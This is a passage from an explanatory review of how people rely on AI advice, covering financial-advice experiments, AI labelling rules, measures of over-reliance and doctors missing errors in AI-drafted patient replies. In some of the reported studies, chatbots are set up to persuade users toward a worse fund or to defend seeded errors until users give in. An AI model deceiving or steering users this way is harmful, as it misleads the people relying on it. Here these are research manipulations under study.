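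Random assignment makes this good evidence, because it gave AI advice to many people who would have avoided it. These people may also have had time to get used to the advice. Musso and Kappes (2023) presented a poster on two experiments, possibly among the three, in which 138 people received advice over 32 rounds and 578 people received it over 26. The research doesn't show whether people were right to listen. Musso and Kappes did not test how profitable the AI's recommendations were, so equal influence could mean that people overcame a prejudice or that they failed to act on a justified suspicion.

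*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) supports the first reading. It reports three experiments in which 1,176 people received investment recommendations from ChatGPT or from a financial professional. They followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them, but when people could choose their adviser, most picked the professional. The paper attributes this to people being unsure what AI can do until they see its recommendations. Since the recommendations came from different sources, people may have preferred ChatGPT's for their content or wording, whatever they thought of AI.

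The same openness harms people when the recommendation is bad. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by over 20 percentage points. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share choosing the better one fell by almost 30 points. The chatbot had just as much influence on participants who were told that a bank had provided it and had an interest in their choice, even though this gave them reason to be suspicious. Human advisers with a financial incentive also steered people towards the fund they promoted, but significantly less effectively.

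There is also evidence that the source of financial advice can affect how closely people follow it. In the field experiment reported in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), bank customers received investment advice from either AI alone or AI and a human banker. According to HEC Paris, the banker's involvement brought customers' decisions closer to the advice by 15.5 percentage points, and the effect was larger for riskier investments. Customers did not think the banker had improved the advice, and the researchers attribute the effect to reassurance.

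This result is hard to reconcile with a general claim that the source doesn't matter. The customers were making decisions at a real bank, where they may have had more at stake than in an online game. A human colleague made no difference in Reis and colleagues' study, but the physician there was only mentioned in a label. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* also reports a meta-analysis that separates people who only judge advice from people who must decide whether to follow it, and finds a strong "human superiority effect" in decisions. That effect fits Musso and Kappes's findings if it mostly reflects which adviser people choose, but contradicts them if it reflects how far people follow an adviser they already have.

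### Why ratings and influence can separate

Rating AI in general is different from deciding whether to follow one piece of its advice. Musso and Kappes suggest that people dislike the technology for reasons largely unrelated to any particular recommendation. Someone may resent AI for threatening their job and still see that its advice to spread their savings is sensible. Kappes also points to young people, who use AI more than older generations but have a more negative attitude to it.

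Preferences are also comparative, so a person who would rather ask a financial adviser than a chatbot may still value the chatbot's advice. If the chatbot has answered and no adviser is available, that person can only use the answer or go without advice. This is the usual situation outside the laboratory, since many people who consult a chatbot can't afford a professional or don't want to wait for one.

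The content of the message may matter even more. A reader can weigh the reasons in an argument about paying college athletes without knowing who wrote them. Medical advice depends more on trusting the source, and an apology depends on it almost entirely, because its value comes from who wrote it. The label's effect is larger where the source matters more, with no clear effect for policy arguments, a small one for medical advice and a large one for apologies. The studies used different measures, so this comparison is only suggestive. Musso and Kappes's result also fits the pattern less well, because an investment recommendation normally gives the reader less to weigh than a policy argument does.

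The gap between how people rate AI and whether they follow its advice may come partly from how each is measured. People can give AI a low rating to express general disapproval without losing anything, but they can lose money by ignoring its advice. Reis and colleagues' participants also risked nothing by saying that a patient in a scenario shouldn't follow the chatbot, because the symptoms weren't their own.

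### Whether distrust catches mistakes

Even when distrust reduces influence, it protects people only if it reduces the influence of wrong answers more than that of right ones. Suppose an AI is right 90 times out of 100, and a reader follows 80% of its answers whether they are right or wrong. If a label lowers that to 70% of both, the reader avoids one wrong answer and gives up nine right ones. The label then helps only if following a wrong answer does more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

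The label experiments mostly show this kind of indiscriminate caution. Altay and Gilardi's label lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones. The advice in Reis and colleagues' study was sound, so any reader who discounted it because of the label made a mistake. Participants in Landrum and colleagues' study did distinguish between pieces of advice, but they were warier of the surprising advice, which was accurate. A reader who judges advice by how surprising it is will reject unexpected truths and accept errors that sound plausible.

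Rejecting an answer doesn't always cancel its influence. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment in which 440 people received a computer's recommendation that disagreed with their own judgment. People were less confident when the advice was presented as coming from AI, and the decline was larger among those who rejected it. This may be reasonable, because disagreement from a competent adviser is a reason for doubt, and someone who accepts the advice no longer disagrees with it. But it means that a low rate of following advice can hide some influence, since a person may keep the right answer and be less willing to defend it.

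Distrust could still help by making people look for evidence. But a label alone gives them little help in deciding what to check, since it applies equally to every sentence in the message. The disclaimers in Denecke and Gabarron's study also did not reliably prompt people to check.

### Messages without a label

Distrust of AI doesn't protect readers from a message they believe a person wrote. In *Human Heuristics for AI-Generated Language Are Flawed* (2023), Maurice Jakesch, Jeffrey Hancock and Mor Naaman showed 4,600 people profiles like those on job, dating and accommodation websites. Participants could not reliably tell which ones AI had written. They took first-person pronouns, contractions and mentions of family as signs of a human author, although AI can easily produce all of these.

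Gallegos and colleagues found a similar result for policy arguments. Of the people who read an AI-written message without a label, 39% thought a person had written it, 31% thought AI had, and the rest were unsure. The models in both studies are now old, and newer ones can imitate a person's style more closely, but readers have also had more practice with AI text.

Practice can make people much better at recognizing AI writing. Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer (2025) asked people who often used AI for writing to judge whether AI had written each of 300 articles. The majority verdict of five such people was wrong about only one article. This finding may not extend to a short email, which contains far fewer clues than an article, and most recipients can't consult four other experienced people.

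Readers can also suspect the wrong people. Khadpe and colleagues describe earlier research in which readers trusted Airbnb hosts less when they suspected that the hosts' profiles were AI-written. If readers can't recognise AI text, some of the hosts they trust less will have written their profiles themselves.

The European Union's AI Act addresses part of the problem by requiring disclosure. Article 50 requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, and to mark AI-generated content in a form that machines can detect. Anyone who uses AI to generate or alter a text published to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that use. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties apply from 2 August 2026.

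The duty to label text doesn't apply when someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it and the text has gone through human review or editorial control. It also doesn't cover a private apology or an email to a colleague, since these aren't published to inform the public. Readers will therefore still receive a lot of AI text without a label, and those who come to expect labels could take a missing label as a sign that a person wrote the message.

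## How researchers tell over-trust from sensible reliance

The four views differ partly because researchers measure reliance in different ways. In the first of Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who consulted the chatbot followed 79.8% of its wrong answers. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) found almost the opposite in *Beyond AI advice*, which analysed ten existing datasets covering more than 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When people had reached a correct answer and the AI contradicted it, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. When the AI was right and they had a different answer, they adopted the AI's only 34% of the time.

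Both results can be true. Berger and colleagues' figures cover only cases where the AI disagreed with an answer the person already had. Shaw and Nave's participants could ask the chatbot before thinking about a puzzle. The 79.8% also includes people who would have made the same mistake without the chatbot.

### Experimental designs

AI systems may make too few mistakes for an experiment, so researchers often add mistakes to the output on purpose, which they call seeded errors. Examples are the wrong puzzle answers in Shaw and Nave's study and the monitoring aid's failures in Skitka's flight simulation. Researchers can also collect an AI's genuine mistakes and show them more often than they would normally occur. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, did this with 125 high-school graduates. Each participant judged eight answers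 by DeepSeek R1 to hard problems in maths, physics and chemistry, and four of the answers were wrong. The researchers point out that when an AI is nearly perfect, people who believe everything it says are right most of the time, so an experiment would hardly detect their over-trust.

Palod and colleagues also chose problems that most participants couldn't solve, and assumed that nobody would look up the answers. This isolates the effect of the AI's explanations, but it rules out the choice of whether to check, which is what the first and third views disagree about.

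In many experiments, people answer a question alone, see the AI's answer and then answer again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI appropriately, and 20 of them used this design. It shows whether the AI changed anyone's mind. If the AI wrongly answered 10 cents to the bat-and-ball puzzle, for example, the design would distinguish a person who gave up the correct answer of 5 cents from one who had already answered 10. But it also makes everyone think before they see the AI's answer. If people normally stop thinking because an answer is available, this design will miss that. People may also be reluctant to change an answer they have just given.

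Researchers must also decide whether the AI's answer appears automatically or only when someone asks for it. Letting people ask is closer to how they use a chatbot, but those who ask may be less sure of themselves or more trusting than those who don't. Results from this design are also easy to misread. Shaw and Nave's participants opened the chatbot on 52.8% of the puzzles where it had a wrong answer, so they followed a wrong answer on about 42% of all such puzzles, roughly half the headline figure. Showing the answer automatically, as in Marcoccia and colleagues' last experiment, better models a summary above search results or a suggested reply in an inbox.

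In simulated work tasks, people produce longer responses. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 77 people to rank 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarise a 700-word scientific article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. Participants had 15 minutes for each task and could use a chatbot built on GPT-4. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to give a wrong ranking, put 11 errors into its account of the article and 20 into its travel advice, and defend these mistakes if anyone objected. They could then count how many errors ended up in people's own summaries and travel plans. This method is closer to how mistakes spread through written messages than asking people to choose between two buttons.

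Logs of real use avoid most of this artificiality. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analyses students' conversations with ChatGPT from a field study. In such logs, the AI makes its own mistakes at its normal rate, and users usually have their own reasons for wanting a good answer. However, logs rarely contain the answer a person would have given alone, and often nobody knows which answer was right. They also record only the chat, so a student who later checked a textbook looks the same as one who didn't.

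### Follow rates and weight of advice

The simplest measures are the follow rate, the share of cases in which people adopt the AI's answer after seeing it, and the override rate, the share in which they reject it. Even these depend on which cases researchers count. Suppose someone answers ten questions and then sees an AI's answers. Six already match, and the person switches to the AI's answer on two of the other four. Under the definitions in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), the agreement fraction is 8/10, or 80%, and the switch fraction is 2/4, or 50%. The agreement fraction includes the six answers that already matched, which the AI may not have influenced.

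Neither number shows whether following the AI was a good idea, so researchers also need separate rates for the AI's right and wrong answers. Shaw and Nave report both rates, but these are closer to an agreement fraction than to a switch fraction because they didn't record what people would have answered before seeing the AI's answer.

For numerical answers, researchers can use the weight of advice, which is how far people move from their first answer toward the advice, as a fraction of the gap between the two. If someone guesses that a town has 20,000 inhabitants, a chatbot's estimate is 30,000 and the person settles on 27,500, the weight is 0.75. It would be 0.75 whether the true number was 30,000 or 20,000, so it doesn't show whether the person was right to move.

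In theory, the best weight depends on how accurate the AI is compared with the person. If neither tends to guess too high or too low and their mistakes are unrelated, the best weight is 0.5 when they are equally accurate and 0.8 when the AI's typical error is half the size of the person's. An average weight can also hide differences between individuals. If half of a group copies the AI and half ignores it, the average is the same as if everyone gave the AI's estimate and their own equal weight.

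### Two reliance ratios

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two ratios that account for both the person's first answer and whether the AI was right. The ratios exclude cases in which the AI confirms the person's first answer.

relative AI reliance = times a person switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one / times the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

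relative self-reliance = times a person kept a right answer against the AI's wrong one / times the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

Suppose someone is wrong at first on eight questions that the AI gets right, and switches to the AI's answer on six of them. Their relative AI reliance is 0.75. On four other questions they are right at first and the AI is wrong, and they keep their own answer on one, so their relative self-reliance is 0.25. Someone who always switches in the first case and never in the second scores 1 on both ratios.

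The ratios exclude cases where the AI confirms a person's existing answer, so they count fewer cases as over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis found that 10 of their 22 studies count any case where a person ends up with the AI's wrong answer, even if they had the same answer beforehand. Another 10 use Schemmer and colleagues' approach, which counts only cases where the person switches from a right answer to the AI's wrong one.

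Schemmer and colleagues tested their ratios with 200 people who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine. With the AI's verdict alone, relative AI reliance averaged 29.6% and relative self-reliance 71.9%. The researchers took the second figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But people kept their own answer almost as often when the AI was right (70.4%), so the high self-reliance seems to reflect stubbornness more than an ability to spot wrong advice.

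A person who ignores every AI answer scores 0 and 1 on the two ratios, one who copies every answer scores 1 and 0, and one who tosses a coin scores about 0.5 on both. The ratios add up to about 1 in each case, so only a sum above 1 shows any ability to tell good advice from bad. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, the sum was 1.01, and 1.08 for people who also saw which words in the review had influenced the AI.

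### Signal detection

Signal detection theory deals with the same problem by separating how well people tell wrong answers from right ones and how readily they override the AI at all. Suppose each AI answer causes some degree of doubt, and wrong answers cause more doubt on average than right ones. The sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains. A reader overrides an answer when their doubt passes a threshold, which researchers call the criterion. If overriding a wrong answer counts as detecting it, then

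d′ = z(share of wrong answers overridden) − z(share of right answers overridden)

criterion = −½ × [z(share of wrong answers overridden) + z(share of right answers overridden)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. If d′ is 0, people can't tell right answers from wrong ones. If the criterion is 0, they don't lean toward either overriding or accepting answers, and if it is positive, they are reluctant to override.

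In Shaw and Nave's Study 1, people overrode 20.2% of wrong answers and 7.3% of right ones. The z-values of these rates are −0.83 and −1.45, which give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.62 and a criterion of about 1.14. This sensitivity is low. A person with a d′ of 0.62 who saw one right and one wrong answer side by side would pick out the wrong one about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The criterion shows a strong lean towards accepting answers.

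The same calculation works for the other experiments. Berger and colleagues define the criterion the other way round, so the table converts their figures.

| Data | Overrode wrong answers | Overrode right answers | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, Study 1 | 20.2% | 7.3% | 0.62 | 1.14 |
| Study 2, no time limit | 25.4% | 19.7% | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| Study 2, 30 seconds | 27.7% | 32.6% | −0.14 | 0.52 |
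| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 1.22 | 0.81 |
| Berger and colleagues, ten datasets | 80% | 66% | 0.43 | −0.63 |

*Calculated from the averages in each paper. Berger and colleagues' figures cover only cases in which the person and the AI disagreed.*

Sensitivity is poor in both of the papers that seemed to contradict each other, but the lean differs. Shaw and Nave's participants were reluctant to override the AI, while the people in Berger and colleagues' datasets were reluctant to give up their own answers. The table also confirms that payment and feedback in Study 3 made people more selective, raising d′ from 0.31 to 1.22, but changed their lean only slightly.

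Signal detection can also change how we read a result. Palod and colleagues conclude that only explanations arguing both for and against an answer improved people's ability to spot mistakes. People who saw these explanations had a d′ of about 0.54, compared with 0.16 for people who saw only the answer. But people who read DeepSeek R1's full reasoning had a d′ of about 0.57. They accepted more wrong answers than the group with two-sided explanations because they accepted more answers overall, both right and wrong. Each group had only 25 people, so small differences between them mean little.

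Calculating d′ from group averages is risky because people differ. If half of a group copied everything and the other half caught every error, the average would describe nobody. Calculating d′ for each person would be better, but someone who sees only three wrong answers may well override none of them, and z of 0% is minus infinity. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measured how well people recognise AI teammates, uses a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total. Zero out of three then becomes 0.5/4, or 12.5%, so d′ can be calculated, but with so few answers the result for any one person is still very rough.

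### Why two views can claim the same numbers

Shaw and Nave's results look like strong evidence of bias, since people accepted four out of five wrong answers that simple arithmetic would have exposed. When right and wrong answers are equally common, and accepting a wrong answer loses as much as rejecting a right one, a person should have no bias toward accepting or rejecting answers.

But access to the chatbot did not make people worse overall. They solved 71.0% of puzzles when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, compared with 45.8% for people without it. If *a* is the share of answers the chatbot gets right, access helps when

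71.0a + 31.5(1 − a) > 45.8

which is true once *a* is above about 36%. Even at the experiment's 50%, people with access averaged about 51%. If the chatbot were right 95% of the time and people behaved in the same way, they would average 69%. Someone who copied every answer would then get 95%, so most of the loss would come from using the chatbot too little.

People's lean can also be sensible given what they believed. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out how the best criterion depends on a person's sensitivity, on how common the signal is and on the costs and benefits of each outcome. When both kinds of mistake are equally costly, this comes to

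best criterion = ln(right answers / wrong answers) / d′

For a d′ of 0.62, the best criterion is 0 if half of the answers are right and 1.12 if two-thirds are. Participants' actual criterion was 1.14, which was almost exactly right if they expected two right answers for every wrong one, a modest expectation of a chatbot. If they expected nine right answers for every wrong one, the best criterion would be about 3.5, and they were too suspicious, because they should have overridden almost no answers.

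Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, propose comparing people with a rational decision-maker who faces the same task. This separates the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom from the loss from failing to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave's figures allow a rough version of this comparison. Their participants chose correctly between accepting and overriding the AI in about 56% of cases. With the same ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but no bias toward accepting or overriding, they would have chosen correctly in 62%. The bias therefore accounts for about six percentage points of the shortfall, and failing to tell right answers from wrong ones accounts for the other 38.

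The two views differ mostly on why sensitivity was low. On the bias view, people could have noticed the mistakes, but the chatbot's answer stopped them from thinking. On the effort view, they saw little reason to work through a puzzle when an answer that was probably right was on the screen, and Shaw and Nave offered a bonus for correct answers only in Study 3. The improvement in that study fits both views, because the bonus could have restored the thinking that the chatbot had suppressed or made thinking worth the effort.

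We can't tell from Shaw and Nave's results whether people over-trusted the chatbot or relied on it sensibly. Shaw and Nave measured trust after the puzzles but didn't report how often people expected the chatbot to be right. They also didn't record whether people tried a puzzle before accepting an answer. A missed mistake lowers d′ by the same amount whether or not the person checked the answer.

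### Trust questionnaires

Questionnaires are the easiest way to find out what people believe about an AI. Schemmer and colleagues asked participants to rate four statements on a seven-point scale, including "I think I can trust the AI" and "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind". The second statement is about motives, so a person could reject it while believing that the AI is nearly always accurate.

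In this experiment, showing people the reasons for the AI's verdict raised their relative AI reliance by about nine percentage points, but their average trust rating barely changed, from 4.45 to 4.40. A researcher with only the questionnaire would have concluded that the explanations had no effect. Raees and Papangelis similarly conclude that ratings of trust and confidence don't show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

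Trust ratings are still informative. Shaw and Nave found that people with more trust in AI were much more likely to follow its wrong answers. But high trust is a mistake only if it exceeds the AI's accuracy, and a rating of 5 out of 7 can't be compared with an accuracy of 90%. Asking people how many of the AI's next 20 answers they expect to be right would be more useful. Steyvers and colleagues used a question of this kind to measure their calibration gap.

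### Behavioural signs in chat logs

Liu and colleagues looked for signs of over-reliance while people were still working. A browser extension recorded their scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses. The researchers cut these records into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and used an algorithm to group similar ones. Of the 154 groups it found, 54 held up on data that the researchers had set aside, and 18 of those were clearly linked to high or low over-reliance. They describe five patterns:

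- When planning the trip, people who kept many of the chatbot's errors copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who kept few did so one to three times and sometimes edited the text afterwards.
- People who kept few errors often began the article and the trip by reading the task page, before turning to the chatbot.
- In the ranking task, some heavily reliant people went back to the chatbot for each item, switching pages three or four times in ten seconds. Less reliant people tended to read its answer once and then do the ranking themselves.
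- When summarising the article, heavily reliant people scrolled quickly and moved large blocks of text, while others placed the cursor precisely and changed individual words.
- Nine people in the ranking task paused for a long time, typed and deleted a question to the chatbot, and in the end accepted its answer.

The last pattern is the most informative for the dispute between the views. These people thought about the answers and checked them, but with the chatbot that had made the error. One question from this group was "But there is no air on the moon?", and one participant reported discussing a disagreement with the chatbot until "it convinced me". This fits better with the view that the wording misleads readers than with the view that nobody checks.

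The other patterns are weaker evidence than they seem. In the article and trip tasks, the over-reliance score counts the seeded errors in the finished text, so anyone who pasted more of the chatbot's text would tend to score higher, whatever they were thinking. Each stretch of activity is also assigned the person's score for the whole task, so the analysis can't show which paste introduced which error. The researchers had told participants to use the chatbot and to take the experiment seriously, warning that their pay might otherwise be reduced, so some may have copied its text because they thought they were supposed to.

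Liu and colleagues acknowledge other explanations, such as the time limit, low motivation and not knowing that chatbots make things up. They also say they have too little data to predict who will over-rely. Their patterns might help a program suggest checks at the right time, but they can't show that an employee who pastes a lot is careless, because a person who has already verified a paragraph also pastes it in one go.

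### From the laboratory to ordinary use

Several measures change with the AI's error rate even when people's behaviour doesn't. One is what Palod and colleagues call "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong. People who saw only an answer accepted 60.4% of right ones and 54.2% of wrong ones, which gives a false trust rate of 47% when half the answers are wrong. If only 5% were wrong and people accepted them at the same rates, false trust would be less than 5%. Sensitivity and the two reliance ratios don't have this problem. But people may also behave differently when the error rate changes, and no formula can correct for that.

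The AI's error rate also affects what counts as a mistake. Schemmer and colleagues' AI was 86% accurate on hotel reviews overall, but they selected the reviews so that it was right on only half of those participants saw. They describe participants' low relative AI reliance as severe under-reliance. But participants were right about 55% of the time alone, so copying the AI on these reviews would have made them slightly less accurate. With a normal selection of reviews, copying it would have made them much more accurate.

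On the effort view, low stakes may discourage checking. Schemmer and colleagues paid 12 cents for each correct review, and Palod and colleagues paid 25 cents for each correct judgment. But Liu and colleagues point out that high stakes could make people defer to an AI, because a professional may want something to blame. A low-stakes experiment can't show which effect is larger.

The kind of AI matters too. In Berger and colleagues' data, the advice on hotel reviews came from a simple statistical classifier that labelled each review without offering arguments. People may find it easier to resist a label than a chatbot that explains itself and answers objections. Even studies of chatbots go out of date quickly. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 and told it to defend every error, so it had no chance to correct itself when challenged.

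Some studies have no adequate comparison with people working alone. Everyone in Palod and colleagues' experiment saw an AI answer, so the results can't show whether people would have done better without one. In Shaw and Nave's second and third experiments, each person did only one puzzle without the chatbot for comparison. Liu and colleagues had no group working without AI on the article and trip tasks. They could still count seeded errors, but they couldn't tell whether the chatbot's help outweighed the errors that came with it.

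Raees and Papangelis identify further gaps in the 22 studies they reviewed. In 20 of them the participants were novices or crowd workers, and seven only simulated the AI. Thirteen measured over-reliance but only eight measured under-reliance, so the research is more likely to find over-reliance. Nearly all the measures also treat an answer as either right or wrong, but a chatbot's reply can be mostly right with one bad sentence. A reader who accepts the reply but deletes that sentence has relied on it sensibly, and a follow rate doesn't capture this.

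### An experiment that would separate the views

A better test would record the missing facts and vary the causes that each view proposes. For example, office workers could use an assistant for several weeks to answer questions about their employer's rules. Each reply would contain several claims and a link to the relevant document. Before starting and every few days afterward, participants would estimate how many of the assistant's next 20 replies will contain a mistake. For a random selection of questions, they would give their own answer before seeing the assistant's reply, so that researchers could see what the assistant changes without requiring this step every time. Another group would do the same work without AI.

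The researchers would then randomly vary how often the assistant is wrong, how long the document takes to search, how serious the consequences of an error are, whether the reply sounds certain and whether it is labelled as AI-written. They would record whether people open the document, and compare each decision with the rule for when checking is worthwhile, using the participant's own estimate of the chance of an error.

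If people are sensibly saving effort, they should open the document more often when it is short, when errors are expensive and when they expect more mistakes. Their estimates of how often errors occur should also become more accurate as they find errors. If they leave the document closed even when their own estimates make a few seconds of checking clearly worthwhile, the view that people stop checking explains their behavior better. If their estimates stay far too low, that would point to over-trust, even if they check whenever those estimates make it worthwhile.

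If people who open the document still accept more errors from confident replies than from hesitant replies with the same claims, the wording must have affected how they weighed the evidence, as the view about wording predicts. If confident replies only make people less likely to open the document, the wording works by discouraging checks, and the first two views are both partly right. Distrust would show up if labeling a message as AI-generated made people reject right and wrong claims alike, even after the assistant had done well for weeks.

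The main difficulty is that when errors are rare, each person sees too few of them for researchers to measure that person's sensitivity well. If 2% of replies are wrong, someone who reads 200 sees about four errors. This is why so many researchers raise the error rate to 50%, which creates the problem the experiment is meant to avoid. One solution is to keep errors rare and give everyone the same seeded error near the end. This reveals little about any individual, but with 500 people in each group it would reliably show a difference between, say, 60% and 70% of people accepting the error.

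## What people do when AI drafts their reply

Someone who sends an AI draft under their own name has to answer for what it says, which should give them more reason to check it than a person solving a puzzle for a few cents. Clinicians' replies to patients are a good test of whether people do check, because clinicians have the training to spot a medical mistake and missing one may harm the patient. More than 100 American health systems use AI to help clinicians answer patients' messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. A clinician can edit the draft, send it as it is or ignore it.

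### Anchoring on a draft

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a starting point. In a 1974 paper, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described spinning a wheel of numbers and then asking people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. People adjusted too little from the wheel's number, even though it had nothing to do with the question.

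A draft is a much more reasonable starting point than a number on a wheel, but it changes the writer's task. A doctor with an empty reply box has to work out what the patient needs to be told or asked, while a doctor with a draft can simply decide whether each sentence is acceptable. That check will remove false sentences but won't add missing information, so anchoring on a draft should lead to omission errors in particular.

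Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux who wrote that she constantly felt sick. The AI suggested telling her that the medication might take some adjustment in diet. The physician instead asked whether she could be pregnant. A doctor could have read the AI's advice several times, found nothing false in it, and still not asked about pregnancy, because that question comes from thinking about the patient.

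Drafts often lack such questions. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) compared clinicians' replies with drafts by three small AI models that had only minimal instructions.

| Content | Clinicians' replies | AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% |
| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% |
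| Medical planning, such as tests | 19% | 82% |

*Share of replies containing each kind of content, from Seegmiller and colleagues.*

The models mostly gave an assessment and a plan where a clinician might first have asked for more information. The real gap between models and clinicians may be smaller, because some of these clinicians were paid to write ideal replies and had guidance on what to include. Better instructions, which explained the different kinds of content to the models, raised the share of drafts with a question about symptoms to 26%.

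### Faulty drafts in a simulated inbox

*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doctors catch mistakes in AI drafts. Twenty primary care doctors each received 18 patient messages, with an AI-drafted reply to review and edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained deliberate errors. One misspelt the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination, and another overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot.

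The remaining faulty draft answered a message about a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a buildup of acids in the blood that can be fatal without prompt treatment. The draft gave generic advice about stomach viruses, which can also cause vomiting and stomach pain. Only five of the 20 doctors flagged the problem, according to Medical Economics.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Each error got past at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and only one doctor caught all four. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited.

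These figures also show that editing a draft is different from checking it. At least 13 doctors missed each error and at most nine sent the draft unedited, so at least four doctors changed each faulty draft and left the error in. Anchoring would produce this result, though we don't know how much these doctors changed, and some may only have added a greeting.

Anchoring can't explain all of the missed errors, because most doctors also missed the misspelt medicine, which was on the screen. Some may have read too quickly, and others may not have known the current vaccination advice. Biro and colleagues suggest that doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound, which is the usual explanation for complacency.

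After the test, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts, 75% thought them safe to use and 70% thought them accurate. By then they had each sent between two and three faulty replies on average. Most evidently hadn't noticed the errors, so the test gave them little reason to trust the drafts less.

All 20 doctors worked from drafts, so the experiment can't show whether drafts make doctors' replies worse. A doctor writing from scratch might also have mistaken the child's illness for a stomach virus or repeated old vaccination advice from memory. But the experiment does show that doctors reviewing a draft can let most of its errors through, which matters because their review is the main safeguard when a health system uses AI drafts.

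The experiment also only partly tests whether responsibility makes people careful. The patients were fictional and nobody could be harmed, so the doctors may have read less closely than they would at work.

Other studies do compare replies written with and without drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo et al., 2025) describes one in which six cancer specialists answered hypothetical messages. Their replies were longer and more consistent with each other when they used GPT-4's drafts than when they wrote alone. In a trial with real patients, doctors with access to drafts also sent significantly longer replies. Longer replies aren't necessarily worse, but they suggest that the drafts influenced what the doctors sent. In the study of cancer specialists, about 7% of the AI drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death, so it matters which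 parts of a draft doctors keep.

### Drafts that staff ignore

Outside the laboratory, clinicians leave most drafts unused. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal et al., 2025) analysed ten months of logs from 75 healthcare staff at a large New York health system. Staff used 19.4% of the drafts. The rate rose from 12% to 20% as the health system refined its instructions to the AI.

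NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* counts a draft as used when staff clicked "Start with Draft" instead of starting with an empty reply. Staff who used a draft took a median of 331 seconds to respond, compared with 355 seconds for those who wrote from scratch, a saving of 6.76%. But staff chose when to use a draft, and they may have done so for messages that were easier to answer anyway.

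Even if the drafts caused the whole saving, time spent on unused drafts could easily offset it. The AI drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that staff never answered. Suppose 100 messages arrive and staff answer 20. If they start from a draft in 19.4% of those replies, they use about four drafts and save roughly a minute and a half in total. Spending one second on each of the other 96 drafts would cancel that saving.

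Hu and colleagues found similarly low use elsewhere, with rates of 12% and 20% in two studies and between 17.5% and 35.8% in a third. In the third study, clinicians used only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. By contrast, the doctors in Biro and colleagues' study sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Part of the difference is that clinicians at work could ignore a draft, while Biro and colleagues asked their doctors to review and edit every one.

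Seegmiller and colleagues estimated how much editing drafts need. They collected 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians at a rural health system, used 144,000 of them to train AI models, and tested drafts on sets of 100 to 300 messages. They didn't watch anyone edit. Instead, they compared each draft with a reply that a clinician had written independently, and used another AI model to count the matching content, the content a clinician would have to delete and the content they would have to add. Their score is equivalent to

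2 × matches / (2 × matches + deletions + additions)

If a draft has ten sentences and the clinician's own reply has five, two of which are already in the draft, the clinician would delete eight sentences and add three. The score is then 4 / (4 + 8 + 3), or about 0.27. The best models in the study scored 0.25 and 0.26, which the researchers interpret as a 25–26% reduction in editing.

That interpretation is generous, because the clinician in the example writes three sentences instead of five but also has to read ten and delete eight, which someone starting with an empty page wouldn't have to do. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author of the study, told Dartmouth that changing 75% of a draft may take more time than writing a new reply. He guesses that drafts will help substantially only when clinicians need to edit less than 30% of the content.

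A good draft can also get a low score. When the researchers treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another clinician, it scored only 0.24. Competent people often answer the same message differently, so many of the estimated edits would be matters of preference.

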